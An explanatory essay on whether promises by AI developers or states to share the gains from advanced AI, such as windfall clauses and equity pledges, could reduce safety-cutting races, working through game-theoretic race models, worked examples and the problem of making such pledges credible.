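# Can promises to share the gains from AI slow a race between developers or states?

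## What is pledged, to whom, and how it could slow a race

A sharing pledge is a public or contractual promise by an AI developer or a state to give others part of the gains it makes from advanced AI. These gains may be money, company shares, access to AI systems or the technology itself. Firms have presented such pledges mostly as a way to be fair to people whose work and lives AI may disrupt. Some researchers think pledges could also ease the competition to build advanced AI, because a developer that expects a share of its rival's success has less to fear from losing and might take fewer risks to win. One view is that sharing pledges can slow a race. Another is that they won't work, because the winner will have little reason to keep them. A third is that only benefits transferred before anyone has won can work.

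### Why competitors cut safety

Racing means giving up safety, or spending more, to reach advanced AI before a rival. The competitors may be companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or states, above all the United States and China. Safety work takes time and computing power. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes how developers in a race invest less in safety research, become less willing to accept delays for installing and testing methods of control, and avoid methods that need a lot of computation or make the system perform worse.

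Each competitor can have good reason to race even when all of them would prefer a slower pace. The winner takes most of the prize, which rewards arriving early. An accident hurts everyone, so a developer that cuts a corner bears only part of the danger it adds. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates these two forces in a model of three laboratories during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The racing laboratories get through it in 18 months, compared with 69 under a common rule on research. Racing also makes catastrophe more likely than it would be under the rule. The contest for the prize explains 65 percent of that difference if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, or 44 percent if that chance is 25 percent. These figures describe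 a scenario, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the model's laboratories would race as hard as he had assumed, so the split partly reflects that assumption. It still matters here because a promise to share the prize changes the incentive to win it, but developers would still bear only part of the danger they add.

Fear of falling behind may push in the same direction. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. Safe development moved a player one step per round, and unsafe development one and a half. Players tended to choose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and after their opponent had just chosen it. The researchers found this pattern in exploratory analysis, after the data had failed to support their preregistered hypotheses,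 so it is tentative.

States can fear losing a race more than developers do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) discusses a remark by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which meant that losing to the enemy was worse than risking nuclear war. Officials who think that way about AI might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of it rather than lag behind a rival. A race can also start without both sides wanting one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that one side's racing changes the incentives the other side perceives, so expecting a race can bring it about.

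### From promise to restraint

The prize gap is the difference, for one competitor, between the value of winning the race and the value of seeing a rival win it. Suppose a laboratory values its own victory at 100 and a rival's at 20. Its prize gap is 80, which is what it gains from a shortcut that turns defeat into victory. If the rival promises to give the laboratory benefits worth 30 should the rival win, defeat is worth 50 and the gap shrinks to 50. The laboratory would also have more to lose from a disaster, because even the outcome in which it loses the race is now worth 50 instead of 20. Both changes make the shortcut less attractive.

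A pledge can slow a race only if a competitor makes it, its rivals believe it, losing then looks less bad to them, and they respond by taking more care or slowing down. Partial belief weakens the effect. If the laboratory thinks the promise has an even chance of being kept, it will value the promised 30 at 15, and its gap will shrink only to 65.

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add a pledge to an existing model of an AI race between firms. They find that firms are willing to invest more in safety when the difference between winner and loser is smaller. Whether firms will trust one another to pay is a further problem in their analysis. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports a related result for states, with a mutual pause on superintelligence holding more easily in its model when the winner's advantage is smaller.

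Whether a pledge is credible is a separate question from whether rivals would change their conduct if they believed it. For example, a government might fully trust a promise of money and still race because it fears the other side's power. A laboratory might gladly slow down in return for a share of its rival's winnings, but see no reason to expect one.

### Who promises what to whom

Most recent pledges come from firms and their founders. Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, said in October 2026 that it would commit 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund inside the company, if stockholders approve. The fund could receive another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's valuation above a set baseline, subject to the board's approval (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Pledges 5% Equity to New Public Benefit Fund*, 2026). Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has decided how its sharing plans would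 work, how transparent they would be or who would choose the beneficiaries (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, 2026).

Anthropic's seven founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their own stock. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the latest private share price. A month later, *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) put the pledge's value at $112 billion. The company's own filing calls the pledge voluntary and revocable, so the founders may change their minds.

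The best-known example of a state promising to share technology with a rival concerns missile defence rather than AI. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, President Reagan offered to share the American technology with the Soviet Union, but Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him.

The recipient of a pledge can be all of humanity, a foundation or fund, the citizens of one country, or a rival. OpenAI has reportedly proposed giving the US government a stake of 1 to 5 percent to start a public wealth fund that would share AI's returns with citizens (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI and the rocket company SpaceX, has promised one SpaceX share to every child in America (The National, *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash*, 2026). Promises to a rival are rarer, but OpenAI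 promised in its 2018 charter to help a safety-minded competitor that came close to building advanced AI first.

A pledge's effect on a race depends heavily on who receives the money. A share for every American child gives a rival laboratory no direct benefit, and the Chinese government has even less reason to value it. Such a gift narrows a rival's prize gap only as far as the rival likes where the money goes. Bova and colleagues model this with two quantities. The pledged share (τ) is the fraction of the prize that the winner has promised to give away. Donation enmity (d) measures how a competitor regards the gifts. It is 0 if they are worth as much to the competitor as keeping the money, and 1 if they are as bad as disaster.

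Clare, Manning and Dennis's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* distinguishes three things that could be shared: financial proceeds, access to finished AI systems, and the resources for building them, such as computing power and expertise. It lists easing the race as one possible motive for sharing, since sharing could make losing seem less harmful. Recipients can spend money as they like, but money may do little for a country that wants a say in how AI develops. Resources would help that country build its own systems, but could also spread dangerous capabilities and add competitors.

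Equity, as in the Anthropic and OpenAI plans, is a claim on future profits and need not bring any control over the company. Competitors can also share technology during the race. In Gan's model, laboratories that publish every capability finding immediately slow to the pace they would have chosen together, because none of them can get ahead. In practice, laboratories publish late and omit some findings.

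Most of these promises would pay out whatever the rival does, but some proposals attach a condition. Clare and colleagues mention access to AI's benefits for countries that adopt common safety standards. Bova and colleagues suggest a pledge that binds only once every competitor has signed it. No firm would then have to give up profits alone, but competitors would only have to sign, not hold back. An unconditional pledge can influence a rival only through the prize gap. A pledge conditional on restraint also gives the rival a direct reason to hold back, if the promiser can tell whether the rival is doing so.

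### Cheap talk, signals and commitments

Arguments over credibility use a few terms from game theory and international relations, which an office example can illustrate. Anna and Ben are up for the same promotion. Anna tells Ben that if she gets it, she will give him half her bonus. Her promise is cheap talk, meaning that she loses nothing by making it or breaking it, so she might make it whether or not she means it.

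If Anna starts passing her best clients to Ben now, she sends a costly signal, an action with a downside that makes it less attractive to someone who is bluffing than to someone who is sincere. She would be unlikely to strengthen Ben if she planned to push him out. Or she could sign a contract that makes her forfeit the whole bonus if she doesn't pay him his half. This is a commitment device, an arrangement that makes keeping the promise the better choice when the time comes, whatever her character.

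She is trying throughout to reassure Ben by signalling that her aims are compatible with his. She could instead have signalled readiness to fight by letting him know that she would do anything to win.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses a wider definition of costly signals, which includes statements that would harm the sender politically, financially or in reputation if it backed down. Under that definition, a public pledge can be a costly signal before anyone transfers money, if breaking it would cause enough of an outcry.

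### The windfall clause

The most fully developed sharing pledge goes back to the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that AI firms promise to distribute to all of humanity any profits above a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year. States could do the same with national income above some huge fraction of world output, such as 90%. Making the promise would cost a firm almost nothing, since hardly any firm would expect to reach the ceiling.

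Bostrom and colleagues later gave two reasons for sharing that do not depend on generosity. First, everyone on Earth bears some of the risk from superintelligent AI, so fairness requires that everyone get some of the benefit. Second, nobody yet knows who will build it, and extra wealth means less to those who already have a lot, so most parties would gain from a kind of insurance that redistributes part of the winnings.

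In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) turned the idea of sharing AI's gains into a corporate commitment. AI firms would promise in advance to give away a set share of their profits if these became extremely large. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) expanded the proposal into a full report of the same name. They wanted a binding contract rather than another statement of principles. The precedents they cited included OpenAI's cap on its first investors' returns and Google's 2004 promise of about 1% of its equity and profits to philanthropy. They were mainly concerned with unemployment and inequality rather than racing, though the 2019 paper suggests that spreading the benefits across borders could reduce hostile competition between countries.

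The report's illustrative scale works like income tax, with a higher rate on each further band of profit:

| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in that band that the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

At the time only Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach the second band, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the third. In their worked example a firm makes $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit, so the pledged share τ is roughly 0.1. At the same rates, a firm whose profits equalled 10% of world output would give away about 18% of them, for a τ of roughly 0.18. In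 both cases the winner keeps most of the prize. It also keeps control of the technology, because the clause distributes only profits.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a firm would send a "convincing, costly signal" of its intention to develop AI ethically by signing. This is in tension with their argument that firms could lawfully sign, and might want to, because the clause costs so little in expectation. They assume that a firm has a 1% chance of earning that $5 trillion by 2060 and would then owe the $488 billion every year forever. Discounted at 10% a year, the cost today is about $649 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

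They also expect firms with better chances of a windfall to be less willing to sign. If so, a signature is weak evidence of good intentions, because even an insincere firm gives up almost nothing by signing if it is unlikely to win. A signature from the leader in a race would be stronger evidence, since the leader has the most reason to refuse.

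## The view that sharing the prize slows the race

Bova and colleagues offer the strongest form of the view that sharing can slow a race, because the firms in their model sign a windfall clause and take more care purely for their own benefit. Their model builds on the AI race model in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Modeling Cooperation, the group behind the windfall version, still relies on its 2021 report in its 2026 funding appeal, *Modeling AI Competition Dynamics for Better Governance*.

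### Capability minus safety

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is how quickly it could build the AI without precautions, given its talent, money and other resources. Each also chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

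The winner's safety level is also the chance of avoiding disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that ruins every team. The losers' precautions don't affect the risk, because only the winner's AI is used.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore the prize gap, measured on a scale from disaster to victory. The model leaves out values above 1, at which a team would prefer disaster to a rival's victory, as officials who took "Better dead than Red" literally would.

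Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities. The most capable team, the leader, can always win, but the closest rival limits how careful it can be. Call the difference in capability between the two the lead, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its chance of enjoying the prize would then be about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets 1 − e with probability s. Overtaking isn't worth it as long as

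(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader gains from adding safety until the laggard is tempted to overtake the leader. It therefore sets its safety level to its lead divided by enmity, or to full safety if its lead is at least as large as enmity.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, for instance, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The laggard could overtake with a safety level just under 0.2, for an expected payoff just under 0.2. Staying behind gives it half of 0.4, or 0.2. If the leader were any more careful, the laggard would try to overtake.

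The average danger of the race depends on how close the teams' capabilities tend to be. Armstrong and colleagues treat each team's capability as a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. The higher μ is, the more skill and resources decide the race and the less a team gains by cutting corners. When every team knows the others' capabilities, adding teams also increases the danger, because the top two are more likely to be close together.

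Knowledge of capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give no risk if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The risk is 18.8% if each team knows only its own capability and 22.9% if both know both. Seeing a rival close behind gives a team an added reason to hurry. Bova and colleagues assume full knowledge in most of their analysis, so they test the clause in conditions that are usually the hardest.

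Armstrong and colleagues already thought people could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. A promise to share the winnings is a more precise way to do this, because firms can negotiate exactly how much to share.

### What the pledge changes

Bova and colleagues have the winner keep 1 − τ of the prize and give away τ. Every firm values the gifts at 1 − d times what the same money would be worth in its own hands, where d is the donation enmity. If there is no disaster, the payoffs are

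- for the winner, (1 − τ) + τ(1 − d) = 1 − τd;
- for a loser, (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d) = 1 − τd − e(1 − τ).

The difference between them is e(1 − τ), so a pledge of half the prize halves the prize gap. But the pledge also makes a safe victory worth less to the winner whenever d is above 0, and a firm with less to lose in a disaster has less reason to be careful. Dividing the difference by the winner's payoff takes account of both changes:

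effective enmity = e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

The leader's safety is now its lead divided by this smaller number. Nothing else in the race changes.

In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, suppose both firms have pledged half the prize (τ = 0.5) to causes they like fairly well (d = 0.2). Effective enmity is then 0.5 × 0.5/0.9, or about 0.28. The leader can raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.72, which cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 28%. The laggard's expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.47. The leader's rises too, from 0.40 to 0.65, although it has promised away half of what it wins. The pledge makes the laggard less eager to overtake, so the leader can take precautions that would previously have put its lead at risk.

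Effective enmity falls for any d below 1, so even gifts that firms don't much like make the race safer, though less so than gifts they do like. At d = 1, when the gifts are as bad as disaster, effective enmity stays at e and the pledge has no effect on safety. If the winner gives away everything (τ = 1), winner and loser end up with the same thing, so neither has a reason to skimp on safety.

### How large a pledge it takes

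The example above fixes the lead at 0.2, whereas Bova and colleagues average over all the leads that chance might produce. Their main case has two firms, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, which they consider neither especially safe nor especially dangerous. For two firms, their formula for the risk of disaster reduces to x − x²/3 when x, effective enmity divided by μ, is at most 1. The figures in this table follow from the paper's equations but do not appear in it.

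| Pledged share (τ) | Donation enmity (d) | Effective enmity | Risk of disaster | Expected payoff of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gifts | 0.50 | 22.9% | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 21.2% | 0.59 |
| 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.43 | 19.8% | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 13.2% | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 15.7% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0% | 0.80 |

If d is 0.2, a pledge of half the prize removes about two fifths of the risk and leaves both firms better off. If d is 0.5, the pledge still makes the race safer, but the firms lose more from giving the money away than they gain from the added safety, so they wouldn't sign.

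The pledges of 0.1 and 0.18 match the illustrative rates that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed for a smaller and a larger windfall. They lower the risk by only two or three percentage points. A pledge of 5%, the portion of its shares that Anthropic plans to commit to its Public Benefit Fund, would lower it from 22.9% to 22.1% under the same assumptions. The model supports the view that sharing can slow a race, but it takes far more sharing than firms have so far discussed.

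Bova and colleagues think that very large pledges are more plausible than they seem. Because a windfall is so unlikely, even a promise to give away all of it costs little today. The benefit, a safer race, is just as unlikely, because it comes only if the race happens. The expected cost and benefit therefore shrink together, so whether a firm gains from signing doesn't depend on how likely it thinks the windfall is. This argument depends on their assumption that no firm can earn windfall profits without also risking disaster. If a firm expected to get extremely rich from harmless AI, the pledge would cost it money without making it any safer.

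### What the model assumes

In the model, the race has one winner, and each firm chooses its level of safety once. Firms don't watch one another, adjust, retaliate or bargain along the way. A unit of safety slows every firm by the same amount, and a disaster hurts them all equally. These simplifications come from Armstrong and colleagues, who defend the model as simple but good enough to give useful insights.

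Firms in the model also assume that the winner will pay what it pledged and that the prize can be freely divided and exchanged. Bova and colleagues let the prize include market share or economic power as well as profits. If a rival mostly fears the winner's power, a promise to share half the profits and nothing else corresponds to a τ well below 0.5.

The model also assumes that the winner and losers value the gifts equally. This fails if the winner's chief executive picks the causes, an arrangement that *A Windfall Clause for CEO Could Worsen AI Race Dynamics* criticises. Suppose the winner values the gifts as highly as its own profits, while the losers value them no more than they value the winner's profits. The winner's payoff is then 1 and a loser's is 1 − e, the same as without a pledge, whatever the size of τ.

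### Sharing in other models of the race

The result also holds in Gan's model of three laboratories, which uses different equations. In that model, part of each laboratory's future value is secure if it avoids catastrophe, and the rest is a prize for commercial leadership. The prize makes up half of the industry's total value in the main scenario. When Gan lowers this to a quarter, the laboratories put 8% of their computing power into capability research instead of 50%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 48.7%. Gan presented this variation as a sensitivity test, not a pledge, but it is equivalent to a promise by the winner to put half the prize into a pot that the three laboratories divide equally.

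Gan's results also suggest why a promise to share might do better than a promise to go slowly. A sharing pledge directly changes how much a laboratory gains by going faster, whereas a laboratory that pledged restraint would still gain by speeding up again, even during the race. If one laboratory kept such a pledge and slowed to the pace that all three would have chosen together, its rivals would slow only partly, from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk would fall to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction possible if all three slowed to that pace. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The Accord leaves the companies free to choose their speed, so in the model each has as much to gain from going faster as before.

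Even complete sharing leaves some risk in Gan's model. With no contest for the prize, the probability of catastrophe is 12%, compared with 6% under a common rule. In the model of Bova and colleagues it would be zero, because their firms hurry only to beat a rival. Gan's laboratories also want their profits sooner, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. A pledge to share the prize changes neither of these. Ending the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, but 69% if racing carries a 25% chance.

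Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, supports sharing the prize by modeling a different kind of race, in which two players decide when to deploy an AI that may turn out to be unsafe. The first to deploy pays an investment cost, and collects the prize if the AI is safe. The other gets a fraction of the prize or nothing. If the AI is unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophe. The expected loss from catastrophe is therefore the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. As a result, players may deploy even when they expect to lose overall, and a worse catastrophe does not deter them.

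This conclusion rests on the strong assumption that a player who holds back must expect its rival to deploy immediately, with the same chance of disaster. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, the laggard must accept a higher chance of disaster to overtake, which deters it somewhat.

In Tan's model, an even split of the prize removes the advantage of going first. Tan calculates the smallest share for the loser that would make the players wait until deployment is worthwhile for the two of them together. This share is L/(I + 2L), where L is each player's expected loss from catastrophe and I is the investment. It is one third when L equals I, and about 48% when L is ten times as large. If a catastrophe threatened everyone on Earth, L would be far larger than I, so the players would need to share almost equally. Tan names the windfall clause as a way to provide the loser's share,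 but a windfall clause gives money to good causes, whereas in the model the money goes to the loser. The two are equivalent only if d is 0.

Tan also sees a use for sharing when rivals monitor one another. Monitoring can calm them while both are far from winning, but near the end it may have the opposite effect, because a laggard that sees the leader about to win may rush out an unsafe system to prevent that. A guaranteed share makes losing less frightening at that point.

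### Why firms might sign

O'Keefe and colleagues expected firms to sign mainly for their reputation. A clause might please customers, reduce the risk of hostile regulation or expropriation, and attract researchers who want to work for a responsible company. They cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid wages 38% lower than firms with a poor one. Bova and colleagues offer a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's approval: signatories are less likely to die or lose everything in a disaster.

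Bova and colleagues test when this reason is strong enough by considering firms that must decide before they know who will lead. If the winner gives away the whole prize, there is no risk of disaster and every firm receives 1 − d, whether it wins or loses. Without a clause, each firm in the main case can expect 0.58, so signing is worthwhile only if d is at most about 0.42. They call this maximum the donation enmity limit. It is slightly lower for smaller pledges (about 0.39 for half the prize), so in this case the most generous clause is also the easiest to agree on.

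The limit rises as the race becomes more dangerous, because firms have less to lose by giving it up. The next table changes one feature of the main case at a time. Its figures again follow from the equations of Bova and colleagues, except the main case's limit of 0.4, which they report themselves.

| Race | Risk without a pledge | Risk if τ = 0.5 and d = 0.2 | Donation enmity limit |
|---|---|---|---|
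| Two firms, μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 22.9% | 13.2% | 0.42 |
| Five firms instead of two | 45.2% | 28.9% | 0.67 |
| Closer competitors (μ = 1) | 41.7% | 25.2% | 0.56 |
| Maximum enmity (e = 1) | 41.7% | 25.2% | 0.71 |

With five firms, the limit is higher than the enmity between them, so firms would sign even if they would rather a rival won and kept everything than see the money go to the chosen causes. Signing protects them from a race that has a 45% chance of ending in disaster. Bova and colleagues warn policymakers against making a race more dangerous to get firms to sign, since the negotiations might fail and leave everyone worse off.

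Some room for agreement also remains when a race is already nearly safe. As μ grows, the limit in the two-firm case approaches 0.25 rather than zero. The clause hardly affects safety at that point, but a firm that doesn't know whether it will win still values a promise that makes losing less bad.

This argument compares a race in which everyone has signed with one in which nobody has. A firm choosing alone might prefer to let the others sign. If it stayed out and won, it would keep the whole prize, and if it lost, it would still benefit from what the winner shared. O'Keefe and colleagues worried about a similar problem and wanted a clause that would not let non-signatories outcompete signatories.

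The remedy that Bova and colleagues propose is an assurance contract, a clause that binds only if everyone signs. Crowdfunding often works this way, with backers paying only if a campaign reaches its target. A firm can't stay out and still benefit from the others' promises, because its refusal cancels the clause for everyone. Each firm will therefore want to sign if it prefers a race with the clause to a race without it.

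However, a single firm can block the agreement. This never happens in the model, because the firms are identical before the race, so either all of them want the clause or none do. Real developers already know something about their positions, and one that expects to win comfortably could refuse to sign, which would release all the others from the agreement. The contract would also have to specify who counts as a competitor and what happens if a new one appears after signing.

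### Staying in the clause as the race unfolds

A firm may sign when the outcome of the race is uncertain and later discover that it is far ahead. Bova and colleagues examine whether it would then want to leave the agreement. They compare an early clause, which firms choose before they know anyone's capability, with a late clause, which they choose once they know everyone's.

For a late clause the leader's decision is enough, since the losers gain whenever the leader does. Write s for the safety the leader would choose without a clause. If s is below 1, the leader gains from any pledged share between two bounds:

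(2d − 1)/d² ≤ τ ≤ (1 − s)/d.

The upper bound ensures that the gifts don't cost more than the added safety is worth. The lower bound matters only if d is above 0.5, when firms dislike the gifts so much that they would lose more than they gain from a small pledge, and only a large one can be worthwhile. Some pledge satisfies both bounds whenever d is no more than 1/(1 + s), a threshold that is at least 0.5 for every leader.

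The leader does best with the smallest pledge that lets it choose full safety. If its lead is 0.2, enmity is 0.5 and donation enmity is 0.2, that pledge is about 65% of the prize and raises its expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.87. An early clause can guarantee full safety only if firms pledge the whole prize, because they might turn out to be exactly level. Firms that wait can therefore reach full safety with a smaller pledge, but Bova and colleagues still advise starting early, because drafting a clause and persuading every competitor to join takes time.

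They average the donation enmity limit for late clauses over all possible leads and find that it is higher than the limit for early clauses in much of the range they examine. The main exceptions are races with high enmity, where both limits tend to be high. In the main case, their formulas give limits of about 0.59 for late clauses and 0.42 for early ones. They therefore conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw from an early clause, though a leader might want to weaken it.

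That conclusion is too optimistic for their own main case. Suppose the two firms have signed an early clause with τ = 0.5 and d = 0.2. The gifts reduce the winner's payoff by 10% of the value of a safe victory. The leader therefore prefers having the clause only if the risk of disaster without it would be at least 10%, which means a lead of 0.45 or less. Only 40% of races have a lead that small, so in the other 60% the leader would rather have no clause. The average of 0.59 obscures this because it assigns a limit of 0.5 to the 56% of cases in which the leader would be completely safe without a clause and could only lose by signing.

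Such withdrawals would do little harm to safety. A leader that wants to leave is so far ahead that it would be safe or nearly safe anyway, and if every such leader left, the overall risk of disaster would rise only from 13.2% to 13.4%. The losers would be worse off because they would no longer receive anything from the winner. They would also have signed knowing that the clause was likely to lapse in exactly the races where they fell furthest behind.

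Bova and colleagues call the windfall clause "highly credible", meaning that firms have no incentive to leave it during the race. A leader benefits from keeping the clause because the pledge holds back the rival behind it. Once the leader has won, it has no rival to hold back, and the model includes no reason for it to pay. The model therefore doesn't establish whether the winner would pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner may become powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

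## The view that a promise to share is cheap talk

The race model includes no reason for the winner to share the gains, so a sceptic can argue that a promise to share them is cheap talk. A developer that doesn't intend to share has at least as much reason to make the promise as one that does. The winner would have to share only after the race, when nobody may be strong enough to force it to. Rivals who foresee this will race as hard as they would have without the promise.

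### Everyone wants rivals to relax

In the earlier example of a pledge of half the prize (τ = 0.5, d = 0.2), the leader can raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.72 if the laggard believes the pledge. A leader that intends to share then expects a payoff of 0.65 instead of 0.40, while one that secretly intends to keep the whole prize expects 0.72. Both benefit from being believed, the insincere leader more so, and the laggard therefore can't tell from the promise which kind of leader it faces.

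Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. They give the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows whether her ability is high or low. If she would be unhappy in a job that doesn't match her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can just ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim that her ability is high. A developer promising to share is like Sally in the second case, because it wants to be believed whether or not it intends to share.

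Talk can convey rough information even when it is not fully honest. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, model a sender who knows a number and a receiver who acts on the sender's report. They find that the sender in effect reveals only the range in which the number lies. Farrell and Rabin explain that the ranges get wider as the sender's wish to exaggerate grows.

Suppose a developer pledging to share its winnings knows what fraction it would really hand over, and rivals consider every fraction from none to all equally likely. The developer would like rivals to expect 10 percentage points more than the truth. They can't trust a precise figure, because the developer would inflate it, but they can trust it to say whether the fraction is under or over 30%. They would expect 15% on average if it said "under 30%" and 65% if it said "over 30%". A developer that would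 really share 20% wants them to expect 30%, which is closer to 15% than to 65%, so it tells the truth. If it wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, rivals couldn't trust even a rough statement like this.

The wish to exaggerate is much stronger in a race. Rivals are less eager to overtake the leader when they expect to receive more, so a leader that still has to cut safety wants them to expect as much as possible, whatever it would really give. Even a vague statement then carries no information.

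### When words are enough

Rival developers do share one interest, since a disaster would ruin them all. Whether this makes talk useful depends on what the speaker would do once the listener believed her. Farrell and Rabin compare two games in which the speaker first promises to cooperate. In a stag hunt, she promises to hunt stag, which two hunters can catch only together, while either can catch rabbits alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, she promises to work hard on a joint project, but each partner does better by slacking whatever the other does.

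| What happens | Speaker's payoff in the stag hunt | Speaker's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Partner cooperates, speaker keeps her word | 9 | 7 |
| Partner cooperates, speaker breaks her word | 8 | 8 |
| Partner doesn't cooperate, speaker keeps her word | 0 | 5 |
| Partner doesn't cooperate, speaker breaks her word | 7 | 6 |

In both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, a speaker who plans to break her word still wants her partner to cooperate. The game theorist Robert Aumann therefore argued in 1990 that even in a stag hunt, an agreement to cooperate gives no information about what the players will do. Farrell and Rabin found this argument strong but suspected that talk would help anyway. Once the speaker in a stag hunt thinks her partner trusts her, she does best by keeping her word, which gets her 9 instead of 8. They call such a message self-committing. In the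 prisoner's dilemma, the trusted speaker gets 8 by breaking her word and only 7 by keeping it.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested Aumann's argument on students in Barcelona. One player in each pair sent a written message before either acted. In the stag hunts, senders who said they would cooperate did so 94% of the time. Both players cooperated in 86% of pairings, compared with 16% when nobody could send a message. In the prisoner's dilemma, senders still said they would cooperate 79% of the time but kept their word in only about one case in ten, and receivers rarely trusted them.

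Messages aren't reliable even in a stag hunt. When Charness made senders choose their action before writing the message, only 57% of their announcements of cooperation were true. In *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton found that letting both players send messages raised cooperation only from 19% to 42%. They concluded that agreements are fragile when each player wants the other to make a particular choice whatever she plans to do herself. Charness repeated their game with messages from only one player and got much more cooperation, though it is unclear whether this was because only one player sent messages or because the experiments differed in some other way.

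A promise to share the prize creates the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma. Hunters in a stag hunt need each other when they act, but in a race the rival holds back first and the winner shares later, when the rival can no longer take back its restraint. The winner therefore has no more incentive to share if its rivals trusted it than if they didn't.

Talk can still help earlier, when firms decide whether to sign a binding clause. If they would all prefer the clause to an unrestricted race, their problem is more like the stag hunt, and discussion can help them settle on terms. But this works only if something makes the clause binding.

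### What it takes to make a winner pay

The payoffs in the model of Bova and colleagues show how strong that something must be. A winner that has avoided disaster gets 1 if it keeps the whole prize and 1 − τd if it pays what it pledged. Let k be the penalty for breaking its word, as a fraction of the whole prize. The penalty could include fines, lost customers, a damaged reputation or a bad conscience. The winner pays only if

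1 − τd ≥ 1 − k, which simplifies to k ≥ τd.

With τ = 0.5 and d = 0.2, the penalty must be worth at least 10% of the prize. This is much less than the half that the winner gives away, because the winner values each dollar given to the causes at 80 cents. If it valued those dollars less, the penalty would have to be larger.

| Pledged share (τ) | Penalty needed if d = 0.2 | Penalty needed if d = 0.5 | Penalty needed if d = 1 |
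|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% of the prize | 5% | 10% |
| 0.18 | 3.6% | 9% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 100% |

Even modest pledges involve large sums. Under the illustrative windfall clause, a firm earning $5 trillion a year would owe $488 billion. If d is 0.2, breaking the promise would have to cost the firm about $98 billion a year.

The payments most likely to slow a rival are also the ones a winner has most reason to withhold. Paying a rival directly makes losing less bad for it than giving to charity would. But a winner that dislikes its rival would rather give to charity, so its d is higher for the direct payment and the penalty has to be larger.

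If there is no penalty for breaking the pledge and everyone knows it, each firm expects the same payoffs as it would without the pledge, so the pledge has no effect on the race. In the example, the leader's safety falls back to 0.4. A penalty too small to get the winner to pay would make winning slightly less attractive, but the losers would still receive nothing.

If the laggard can't distinguish a leader that would share its gains from one that wouldn't, the sincere leader has to race at the same dangerous speed as the insincere one. A commitment device would therefore be valuable to the sincere leader itself.

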